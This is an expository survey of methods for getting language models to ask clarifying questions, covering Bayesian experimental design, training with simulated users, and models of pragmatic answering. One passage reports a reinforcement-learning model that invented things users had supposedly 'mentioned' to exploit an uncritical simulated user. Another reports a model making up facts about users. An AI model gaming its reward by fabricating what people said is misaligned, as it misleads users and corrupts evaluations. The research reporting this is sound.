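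Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 20 Questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B asked the questions, and language models also answered them. BED-LLM had the highest success rate for every model in every category. The table shows the percentage of targets that GPT-4o identified with the full method and with simpler alternatives.

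| How GPT-4o chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a question directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Picked from sampled questions without a calculation | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Used the most even split | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Used BED-LLM without filtering the hypotheses | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Used the full BED-LLM method | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Filtering matters because models often propose hypotheses that contradict earlier answers, and do so more as the conversation grows. BED-LLM measures uncertainty using the model's probabilities for short answers, because the model's probabilities for long descriptions depend heavily on the wording. A version that used probabilities for hypotheses instead identified 68% of animals with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 95% for the standard version.

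To test preference elicitation, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 write a paragraph about the tastes of each of 200 real film viewers, based on their ratings. A language model then played a user with those tastes. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. No person answered the questions or rated the recommendations. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of a model that wrote its questions directly, but the direct approach was often nearly as good. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families, which is closer to real use.

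### Where the method breaks down

All these calculations depend on the language model's probabilities. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of price-minded travellers and 10% of others would say yes to a question, when the true figures are 70% and 30%. A yes should multiply the odds in favour of price by about 2.3, but the assistant multiplies them by 9. After two such answers, it has multiplied the odds by 81 instead of about 5.4, and may stop asking too soon. Similar questions can add to this overconfidence because CA-BED treats answers as independent once the hypothesis is known, so it can count "I hate early starts" and "I don't want to leave at six" as two separate pieces of evidence.

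To get better probabilities, BED-LLM usually reads them from the model's internal scores for each answer. Arnould and colleagues have the model write them out as numbers, because many chat models don't provide those scores or give nearly all the probability to one answer. They then adjust the numbers to allow for mistakes. Multiple-choice questions can still fail, as they did in the detective game, where the model had trouble writing options that did not overlap.

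A second problem arises when the true objective is missing from the hypotheses. Suppose the traveller is afraid of flying, but none of the assistant's hypotheses includes this fear. A question about it would score close to zero because every hypothesis predicts the same answer. The assistant would therefore be unlikely to ask it, even though the answer would show that its hypotheses are wrong.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, show a similar effect in a model they trained to ask informative questions. When all the training hypotheses were mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward. The resulting model was worse at identifying other animals than it had been before training, and worse at identifying mammals than a model trained on a wider range of animals.

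BED-LLM can add hypotheses as the conversation goes on, and its film questions always include "none of the above". If a person chooses that option, the learner finds out that the others don't fit, but not what is missing. An open-ended question can directly reveal something missing, such as a fear of flying, but it is hard to score in advance because the learner would have to assign probabilities to an enormous number of possible replies.

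The third problem is the amount of computation. With 15 hypotheses and 15 questions, BED-LLM needs 225 sets of answer probabilities before it can ask anything, plus those it uses for filtering. Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a person's answer is worth far more than the computation. That may hold for a medical decision, but a traveller might not wait several minutes for the next question. In tests by Kriz and colleagues, BED-LLM took about 40 minutes per game of 20 Questions. Their trained model took 39 seconds because it had learned to choose questions without repeating the calculation.

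The trained model, a version of the small Gemma 4 E4B, also beat BED-LLM in most categories. BED-LLM did only modestly better than the original model did when it reasoned before each question, and in some categories BED-LLM did worse than the original model without reasoning. So BED-LLM's large gains on older models do not extend to every newer one, and it is no longer the best available method for small models.

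It is less clear how much the calculation still helps stronger models. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average person at Battleship without any help, and Kobalczyk and colleagues saw smaller gains as models improved, so the findings about GPT-4's weaknesses in GATE and OPEN are a poor guide to current models. But a newer model may still benefit from scoring its questions. In 20 Questions, CA-BED raised the success rate of Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a 2026 model, from 61.3% to 82.9%.

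## Training language models to ask

The methods in the previous section add a calculation to a language model that is already trained. Developers can also train the model itself to ask useful questions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found friction in 49.7% of them. Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. According to Illingworth's *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (2026), the study found that users caused 19.4% of the friction, mostly by saying too little, and the model caused 38.6%. Most often both contributed, because the user asked vaguely, the model guessed, and both built on the guess.

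### Why ratings of single replies favour guessing

Laidlaw and colleagues observed that rating single replies discourages questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue that a question becomes useful a turn later, when the model uses the answer, but the rater never sees that turn. A complete answer that guesses what the user meant therefore looks better to the rater than a question.

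Suppose four travellers rate the trip assistant. Two care most about price, one about speed and one about emissions. The assistant can book the train at once, which suits everyone except the traveller who cares most about speed, or it can ask whether speed matters most. If the travellers rate the assistant's first response, booking the train gets better ratings, because the question gives nobody a trip. If they wait for one more exchange before rating, asking does better, because it leads to the right booking for all four.

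Zhang and colleagues trained models to ask clarifying questions by rating each question on the final answers it led to. They started with questions that people had typed into Google, many of which had several acceptable answers depending on what the person meant. A language model played one user for each answer. The model in training proposed six clarifying questions. For each one, it received every simulated user's reply and gave that user a final answer. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better output in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

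For comparison, they scored the same questions with a standard reward model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that it gives.

| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks first, with no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
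| Always asks first, trained on scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks first, trained on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring the final answers helped all three models, while scoring the question alone helped Llama 2 but made almost no difference to the other two. GPT-4 played the users in these tests and could see the answer each user expected. The researchers rejected any reply that contained the answer, but other replies may have hinted at it. Asking raised scores even on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was little to clarify.

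Teaching a model when to ask proved harder. Another version could also answer directly, and ties went to the direct answer to discourage needless questions. With Llama 2, this version answered directly 44% of the time. In 53.7% of cases, its choices matched people's judgements of whether the question was ambiguous, barely more than the 52.1% for choosing at random. Its F1 score was 24.3, well below that of the version that always asked.

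### Looking further ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. To score a reply, their program simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages the results:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

Task success compares the final document, code or answer with a reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Interactivity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. Simulating two further turns balanced accuracy and computation well.

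In one example, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not request. The trained model first asks how the user wants the text processed. The code scored higher when each reply was rated for helpfulness on its own. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher when the rating was based on simulated continuations of the conversation.

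The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. One trained version solved 13.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of difficult maths problems, while the prompted model solved 11.0% and 12.5%. The gap in interactivity when editing documents was much larger, with the trained version scoring 92 out of 100 and the prompted model 62, but the training had rewarded interactivity directly.

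Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the model that was only prompted to ask questions, and one complained that it repeated the same ones. The trained model had a milder form of this problem and sometimes asked for information people had already given.

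### What to reward in a question

Another approach is to start with a good final reply and reward the questions that make it more likely. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, paired everyday requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, with invented personas. They produced 25,500 pairs and used them as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the request and the persona, then writes a tailored reply to serve as the target.
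2. The model in training, Mistral-7B, sees only the request. It holds ten short conversations with another model that plays the persona.
3. The program keeps the conversation that makes the target most probable, according to the original Mistral-7B.
4. Mistral-7B trains on the questions from that conversation and on the reply it wrote afterwards.

The process then repeats, with the newly trained model asking the questions.

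This reward is closely related to information gain. In the trip example, the average of log₂ P(true objective) is −1.5 before any question and −0.69 after a truthful answer about speed. This rise of 0.81 bits equals the question's expected information gain. STaR-GATE measures the same kind of rise in the log probability of a written reply instead of an objective, so it needs a target reply for every training example but no list of possible objectives.

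After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 72% of cases. Much of the improvement came from using the answers better. When the original model wrote replies from the trained model's conversations, GPT-4 preferred them in at most 57% of cases, and the advantage disappeared after a third round.

Andukuri and colleagues also tried two variations that failed. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. A model trained on GPT-4's target replies started making up facts about users, because those replies used details from the persona that had never come up in conversation.

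Rewarding questions for making the right answer more probable gave F1 scores of 27.2 with Llama 2 and 31.5 with Gemma in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Their own reward, which counts correct final answers, gave 32.8 and 33.9.

In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) rewarded information gain directly, using games of 20 Questions with a known list of eight candidates. Llama 2 generated the questions and worked out the answer for each candidate. A question that split the list in half provided 1 bit. They paired these questions with ones that provided less than 0.8 bits and used 55,000 pairs for DPO. A question that picks out two of eight candidates provides 0.81 bits, so the questions rejected at the start of a game were those that picked out a single candidate or did not divide the list.

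On new items from familiar categories, training raised the success rate from 56.7% to 68.9% and reduced the average number of questions in successful games from 7.1 to 5.2. With lists of celebrities, a very different subject, the success rate hardly changed, but games took 5.1 questions instead of 7.6. The training data also had to include bad questions. When the model trained only on good ones, its success rate on the familiar categories fell to 46.6%.

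This method needs neither people nor a stronger model, but it relies on a fixed list of equally likely candidates and on clear yes-or-no answers. Like any method based on information gain, it can also favour questions that do not improve the decision.

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask questions without using a reward. Its two-stage method borrows from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise that a program has added. The first stage starts with a complete profile of someone's taste in films. A large model, Gemini 2.0, sorts the profile from general to specific and writes a question about each part. A program then deletes the answers one at a time, most specific first, until the profile is empty. In the second stage, a smaller model, Gemma 7B,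 sees a partly empty profile and learns to ask the question that would restore the next piece.

The trained model usually asks about genre and period first, then about directors and tone, and finally about details such as special effects. The researchers tested it by letting it ask a simulated user up to ten questions and comparing the resulting profile with the original. Two measures of shared wording rose, ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

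These measures show how much of the profile the model recovered, but not whether it would recommend better films. The model also learns to ask general questions before specific ones, regardless of how much the answers matter. If one specific fact, such as a traveller's fear of flying, would change the decision, a model trained this way might not ask about it until late in the conversation.

### Learning from other people's preferences

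All these methods train a language model to choose its questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a much simpler statistical model to choose them. The paper addresses the "cold start" problem, in which an assistant knows nothing about a new user. In its example, a physical therapist and a patient both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain instructions, but neither says so.

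Their system, CAPE, relies on preferences tending to go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The system learns these patterns in advance from other people's complete preference profiles. For each task it considers 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, which a user can rate from 1 to 5 or say they have no preference about. A separate Bayesian linear regression predicts the rating for each criterion from what the user has said about the other 14:

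rating = weights × answers so far + noise

The regression's 28 inputs record whether the user has rated each of the other criteria and what rating they gave. With a constant term, this makes 29 parameters for each criterion, or about 12,000 for the whole system. After every answer, CAPE updates its predictions for all the criteria it has not asked about. It then asks about the criterion with the highest expected information gain or the one whose rating is most uncertain. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply.

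Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on questions about medicine, mathematics, social situations and common sense. Each area had 100 problems, none of which appeared in training, and each problem had 50 simulated users, who typically cared about only two to four criteria. The main comparison was with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several conversations about the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model received a reward only at the end of each conversation, based on how well its final reply suited the user.

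In the table, 0 is the score of a generic reply and 100 is the score of a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting Llama to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
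| Asking nothing and assuming average preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning scored lower than CAPE in all four areas, but it also scored lower than asking no questions in three of them. Most of CAPE's score comes from knowing what people usually want, and its five questions add about five points. The first two methods had no access to other users' preferences, so their low scores don't show that their questions were bad.

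Reinforcement learning did poorly because a single reward after five questions barely indicates which question helped. The model learned to ask questions that worked fairly well for most people and largely ignored the answers. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE changed its next question 39–62% of the time. The model trained by reinforcement learning did so at most 28% of the time, and in mathematics it asked every user the same questions. It needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score in mathematics and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two areas, it scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

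In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. Both systems first ask how much each user wants a conversational tone. The first user rates it 5 and the second rates it 1. CAPE then asks the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions, and after five questions it has found all three of each user's preferences. The other model asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

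Bose and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs exponentially more training examples as the number of questions grows, whereas learning correlations from complete profiles avoids this growth. Their result does not rule out reinforcement learning in general. They suggest a fairer test, in which a model keeps CAPE's regressions and receives a reward after each question.

Choosing CAPE's questions at random, while still using the correlations to interpret the answers, reduced the final score by only 0.01 on a five-point scale. Five carefully chosen questions did as well as about six random ones. Without the correlations, even asking many questions barely improved on assuming average preferences. The choice of questions may have mattered little because five questions already cover a third of the 15 criteria. Bose and colleagues expect planning to matter more when the learner can ask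 fewer questions or has a weaker model of people's preferences.

### Errors learned from simulated users

Most of these methods depend on simulated users for training, testing or both. A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its simulated user, and a test with the same simulated user won't reveal the problem.

Bose and colleagues found a clear case in another model they trained by reinforcement learning, which asked its questions in ordinary language. A cooperative simulated user added a sentence or two to each answer. The model learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had not mentioned. In one conversation about a medical case, it told a simulated violin maker that he had mentioned his familiarity with diagnosis, a preference for hearing things repeated, and knowledge of complications from blood transfusions. A person would probably have objected,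 but the simulated user said he had a basic understanding of diagnosis, and otherwise said he had no strong preference or left the decision to the model.

The simulated user never corrected these inventions, so they did not lower the reward. The model also failed to discover that this user wanted symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and wanted to go through the material at his own pace. In their main tests, Bose and colleagues used a passive simulated user that only gave a rating or said it had no preference. This kept the model from benefiting from a user who went along with it, but it also made the conversations less realistic.

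STaR-GATE's success also depended on which model played the user. Its win rate was 72% with the model that had played the personas during training, but fell to 65% with a second model and peaked at 62% with a third. Andukuri and colleagues suggest training with several simulated users, though they note that the second and third models may simply have been worse at role-play. Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained both the questioner and the simulated user on questions from the same source, and scores were higher when the two worked together. Some of that improvement may not carry over to people, who have had no such training.

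### Training on withheld details and testing with people

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested whether training with simulated users helps real ones. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs. A program broke each description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but had instructions to answer only what it asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was

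recovered share = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details

The training compared 32 attempts at each request and reinforced those that recovered more details than average. Most attempts would include details that are easy to guess, such as plates on a breakfast table, so the comparison mainly rewarded questions that uncovered less obvious ones.

On 78 new images, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details when it could ask one question for each, up from 27.7% before training. When neither version could ask questions, the trained one recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the improvement came from the conversation and not from better guessing.

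The researchers also trained a version with an impatient simulated user who could stop answering at any point. They expected this version to learn to ask the most important questions first, but with impatient users it recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

In a preregistered study, 76 people each saw six photographs and tried to get an image generator to reproduce them. For each one, they wrote a request, answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, up to 15, and then received one image. Each person used the trained assistant for three photographs and the untrained one for the other three, which gave 456 rounds.

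| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Increase in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Increase in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches with the trained assistant while answering fewer questions. But the questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The improvements were small on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and the study did not test whether people would notice them. It compared the trained assistant only with its untrained version.

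This is good evidence that training with simulated users can help real people communicate a fixed goal. The participants always knew the right answer because they could look at the photograph at any time, whereas a traveller who has not decided how much an early start bothers her has nothing similar to check.

People also stopped sooner with the better assistant, unlike the impatient simulated user, whose patience did not depend on which assistant was asking. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have said enough, and propose simulating users who take into account what the assistant still needs to know.

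### How often models ask

Language models without special training often guess when a question is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues tested models on clear and ambiguous questions about short passages. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, asked for clarification on 15% of the ambiguous questions, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 16%. CollabLLM, which had been trained on coding tasks, asked on 53%. But it also did not directly answer 28% of the clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, so some of the increase came from asking more often whether or not a question was ambiguous.

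Evaluations of newer models in 2026 had similar results. Pranav and colleagues report that before training, Qwen3-8B rarely asked questions when it could choose whether to. After training it asked many more, but still stopped too early. The share of hidden details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower when it chose when to stop than when it had to ask one question per detail.

Leading models also failed to ask appropriate questions, even when prompted to, in results that Bose and colleagues cite from PrefDisco, the 2026 benchmark that supplied their simulated users. In 29% of attempts to find out what the user wanted, the final reply suited the user less well than a generic reply would have.

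## How answers depend on why people think they were asked

People often answer a yes-or-no question with information it didn't literally ask for. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, Clark (1979) had a caller telephone 100 liquor merchants in the San Francisco area and ask whether "a fifth" of Jim Beam (a fifth of a gallon of bourbon) cost more than a stated amount. The amount was $5 for half of the merchants and $6 for the rest. Because of a California pricing law, nearly all shops charged between $5.59 and $5.79, so the correct answer was yes for $5 and no for $6. Of the merchants, 22 gave only the yes or no, 31 added the price, and 46 gave the price without saying yes or no.

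The merchants had to guess why the caller wanted to know. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) describes another experiment, in which the caller gave merchants a clue. She said either "I want to buy some bourbon" or "I've got $5 to spend", then asked whether a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Merchants answered with just yes or no significantly more often when she had said she had $5 to spend. A caller with $5 only needs to know whether she can afford the bottle, while a caller who just wants bourbon will need the price.

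Even the word merchants used to say yes depended on what they thought the caller meant. When she asked "Could you tell me the price?", only 20% of the affirmative replies were "yes", and the rest were "yeah", "sure" or "uh huh". When she asked whether the bottle cost more than $5, 70% were "yes". Clark suggests that merchants gave the more formal reply when they thought the caller wanted the literal question answered.

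The answer models in earlier sections mostly describe a *literal answerer*, who answers the question as worded without considering why it was asked. Most of Clark's merchants behaved more like *pragmatic answerers*, who infer the asker's purpose from the question and give an answer that serves it. A learner that expects literal answers can misunderstand pragmatic answerers.

### Speaking and asking as choices

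The Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, treats speaking as a choice between utterances. A speaker prefers an utterance that would lead a listener to the truth and that takes little effort to say. Warstadt, Agha and Franke (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, give the standard formula:

P(utterance | world) ∝ exp(α × (log P_L(world | utterance) − cost of the utterance))

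The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. P_L is the probability that a listener who takes the utterance literally would assign to the true state of the world. The coefficient α sets how reliably the speaker picks the better utterance, as β does in the logistic model of choice.

Suppose a traveller is equally likely to be free in the morning or in the afternoon, and can say only "in the morning" or "before the evening". Taken literally, the first phrase gives the morning a probability of 1 and the second gives it 0.5. With α = 1 and no utterance costs, a traveller who is free in the morning says "in the morning" two-thirds of the time and "before the evening" one-third of the time. One who is free in the afternoon can only say "before the evening". A listener who knows this and hears "before the evening" should therefore assign the afternoon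 a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Although the words fit both times equally well, a traveller who was free in the morning would probably have said "in the morning".

A question does not inform the listener about the world in this way, so the framework needs another account of why people ask questions. In *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems* (2003), the linguist Robert van Rooy proposed that they ask questions to make better decisions. On this view, a question is worth its value of information to the asker.

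A person asked a question can use this idea in reverse and work out which decisions would make the question worth asking. For example, the trip assistant's question about price has no value if the assistant is choosing only between the train and the flight. A traveller who understood this might conclude that the assistant is considering another option, such as the cheap overnight bus, and answer accordingly.

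### Questioners with private goals

Hawkins and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model of one question and one answer. The questioner has a private goal *g*, which is some feature of the world she wants to learn, such as the price of a bottle. She chooses a question *q* according to

P(q | g) ∝ exp(expected information gain about g − cost of q)

This is close to the expected information gain that a learner uses to score questions, but it counts only information about the goal. The paper measures the gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the two distributions are the questioner's beliefs about her goal before asking and the beliefs she would expect to hold afterwards.

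To predict the gain, she needs a model of how the other person will answer. Hawkins and colleagues define three answerers, each of whom knows the true state of the world *w* and picks an answer *a*:

Literal answerer: P(a | q, w) ∝ P(a) × P(w | q, a)

Explicit answerer: P(a | q, w) ∝ P(a) × P_q(w | q, a)

Pragmatic answerer: P(a | q, w) ∝ P(a) × the sum over goals of P(g | q) × P_g(w | q, a)

In each formula, P(a) reflects how readily people give answer a in general. The last factor is the probability that someone who took the question and answer at face value would assign to the truth. The literal answerer cares about the whole truth, and the explicit answerer only about the part the question mentions. Only the pragmatic answerer considers why the question was asked, and it cares about the part of the truth the questioner probably wants to know.

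The pragmatic answerer infers the goal with Bayes' rule:

P(g | q) ∝ P(q | g) × P(g)

Here P(q | g) describes a questioner who expects an explicit answer. The pragmatic answerer's model of the questioner therefore contains the questioner's model of an answerer. A pragmatic questioner adds another layer by expecting a pragmatic answer.

In the model of Clark's calls, a caller may want to know the exact price, whether it is above $5, or whether the store takes credit cards. Hawkins and colleagues gave the credit-card goal a probability of 40%. They split the remaining 60% evenly between the two price goals after "I'd like to buy some whiskey", and nine to one in favour of the $5 threshold after "I only have $5 to spend". The pragmatic answerer stated the correct price with probability 0.18 after the first opening and 0.11 after the second. The explicit answerer could not use the opening, so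 it behaved the same in both cases.

This difference is in the same direction as Clark's result, but a plain yes or no was still the model's more likely answer after either opening. In Clark's experiment without an opening sentence, 77 of the 100 merchants stated the price. The researchers themselves also chose the probabilities of the goals, so the calculation shows that the model can produce the effect but does not test the model against new data.

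### The dalmatian and the poodle

To test this quantitatively, Hawkins and colleagues designed a game in which a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale hide behind four gates. The questioner has to find one of the animals, and the answerer knows where they all are. The questioner can ask only "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?", so they can't ask about the poodle directly. The answerer replies by opening one gate. The restriction imitates conversations in which politeness or effort rules out the direct question, as when someone hoping for leftovers asks, "Are you gonna eat that?"

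An explicit answerer who hears "dog?" is equally likely to reveal the dalmatian or the poodle, because both are dogs. Revealing the animal that the questioner wants provides 2 bits of information, because it singles out one gate from four. Revealing a different animal rules out one gate and provides 0.42 bits. The table gives the average gain from each question if the answerer is explicit. (It averages the gains from the possible answers, which is slightly simpler than the paper's formula.)

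| Animal the questioner wants | "Dalmatian?" | "Dog?" | "Pet?" | "Animal?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 2.00 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Poodle | 0.42 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Cat | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Whale | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The best question for each goal is the narrowest one that covers it, so someone who asks "dog?" probably wants the poodle. If she wanted the dalmatian, she would have asked about it directly. This inference is stronger when questioners choose the best question more reliably. The model sets that reliability with an optimality parameter, a power to which it raises all the choice probabilities before rescaling them. With a power of 5, a questioner asks "dog?" about 58% of the time if she wants the poodle and about 6% of the time if she wants the dalmatian. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, hearing the question makes the poodle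 about ten times as likely as the dalmatian, so a pragmatic answerer reveals the poodle.

In the first experiment, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 125 people online and excluded 11 who were confused by the instructions or were not native English speakers. Each person played both roles, choosing a question for each of the four goals and a gate for each of the four questions. They saw no results during the game, so they could not learn from feedback.

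People mostly played as the pragmatic model predicts. They tended to reveal the poodle when asked about a dog, the cat when asked about a pet, and the whale when asked about an animal. The pragmatic model's predictions correlated with people's choices of gate at 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the explicit model. The literal model predicted no preference, because opening any gate reveals the same amount about the world as a whole.

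This is good evidence that people can infer a questioner's goal from the questions she passed over. But the instructions told answerers to keep the questioner's restrictions in mind. A pilot version put less emphasis on some features of the game, including what the answerer knew about the restrictions, and its players seemed to be a mix of explicit and pragmatic. The pilot had other flaws, so we can't tell from it how much the instructions mattered.

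The experiment could not show whether questioners expect pragmatic answers, because both remaining models predicted much the same questions, with correlations of 0.96 for the explicit questioner and 0.99 for the pragmatic one. A second experiment, with 50 new recruits, distinguished between the two models using only the dalmatian, the poodle and the cat. The questioner had to find one of the two dogs and could ask only "dalmatian?" or "cat?".

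If the answerer is explicit, neither question helps someone who wants the poodle. But a pragmatic answerer would realise that nobody in this game wants the cat, and that anyone who wanted the dalmatian would have asked for it, so "cat?" should get the poodle. After ten exclusions, people with the poodle goal leaned towards "cat?" (the reported statistic corresponds to 26 out of 40), but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

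This preference did not appear on people's first trials. The test was weak, since only about 15 people had the poodle as their first goal, judging by the reported statistic. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that these people may not have considered the dalmatian a possible goal until they had to find it themselves. People may consider the asker's purpose when answering more readily than they consider the answerer's reasoning when choosing a question.

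### From private goals to decisions

The questioner in the 2015 model wants information for its own sake. In *Relevant answers to polar questions*, Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) instead model a questioner who has a decision to make. Their model, PRIOR-PQ, applies to *polar questions*, which call for a yes or a no. In its main example, a bar serves only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A correct answer is "no", but a helpful bartender will mention the iced coffee and probably not the wine.

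*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) defines a *decision problem* D as the possible states of the world, the options, the utility of each option in each state, and the questioner's beliefs about which state she is in. The problem's value V(D) is the expected utility of the option she will choose, allowing for some error in the choice.

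The questioner imagines a literal answerer who says only a truthful yes or no. She chooses her question according to

P(q | D) ∝ exp(α_Q × (average of [V(D after the answer) − cost of the answer] − cost of q))

The pragmatic answerer then infers the decision problem from the question:

P(D | q) ∝ P(q | D) × P(D)

Finally, the pragmatic answerer chooses a reply *r* according to

P(r | q) ∝ exp(α_R × average over D of [λ × V(D after r) − (1 − λ) × gap in beliefs − cost of r])

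The gap in beliefs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the questioner would believe after the reply and what the answerer believes. The weight λ sets how much the answerer cares about helping with the decision compared with informing the questioner about the world in general. At λ = 1, only the decision and the effort of replying matter.

The utilities came from 453 people, who rated from 0 to 100 how happy someone would be to get one item after asking for another. The average rating was 96 for the requested item, 57 for the best substitute, such as iced coffee, 36 for a similar item, such as soda, and 24 for an unrelated one, such as Chardonnay. If the bartender is sure that the customer wanted iced tea, mentioning the iced coffee helps the customer decide as much as reading out the whole menu, because she would choose the iced coffee anyway. It also takes fewer words. The full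 list becomes more useful if the bartender is less sure what the customer wants.

Linglib, a library of linguistic theories in computer-checkable form, includes a general version of this trade-off. When two replies help the decision equally, the shorter one scores higher if the effort saved outweighs (1 − λ) times the extra information in the longer one. Linglib also includes a proof that, ignoring effort, PRIOR-PQ ranks polar questions in the same order as van Rooy's measure.

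### Iced tea, blankets and mirrors

Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) collected the human answers for *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*. They gave each of 162 people four of 30 short scenes like the one in the bar and asked them to type a reply. The table compares these replies with PRIOR-PQ's predictions.

| Reply | People | PRIOR-PQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions only the best substitute (iced coffee) | 52% | 62% |
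| Mentions nothing else that is available | 20% | 22% |
| Mentions a similar item (soda) | 18% | 14% |
| Lists everything | 10% | less than 1% |
| Mentions an unrelated item (Chardonnay) | 0% | less than 1% |

The model gets the main pattern right but underestimates how often people list everything. The researchers fitted its parameters to these same replies, so the close match is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new replies would be.

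A bartender could also choose iced coffee because it resembles iced tea, without thinking about the customer's purpose. A second experiment, with 130 recruits, tested this by changing the purpose while keeping the question and the options the same. In one scene, someone asks, "Do you have a blanket?" The person answering has a pillow, a sleeping bag, some bubble wrap and a carpet. If the asker is having friends to stay overnight, the sleeping bag is the best substitute. If she has to pack a large mirror, the bubble wrap is best. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people's offers differed between the two situations and tended to suit the asker's task. General similarity cannot explain this difference, because a blanket is equally similar to bubble wrap in both cases.

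PRIOR-PQ accounts for both experiments, but with very different values of λ. According to Linglib, the best fit was 0.96 for the iced-tea study and 0.29 for the blanket study. The simulated answerer gives almost all the weight to the decision in the first study, and more weight to conveying information generally in the second. A learner could not assume that a value fitted to one kind of conversation holds in another.

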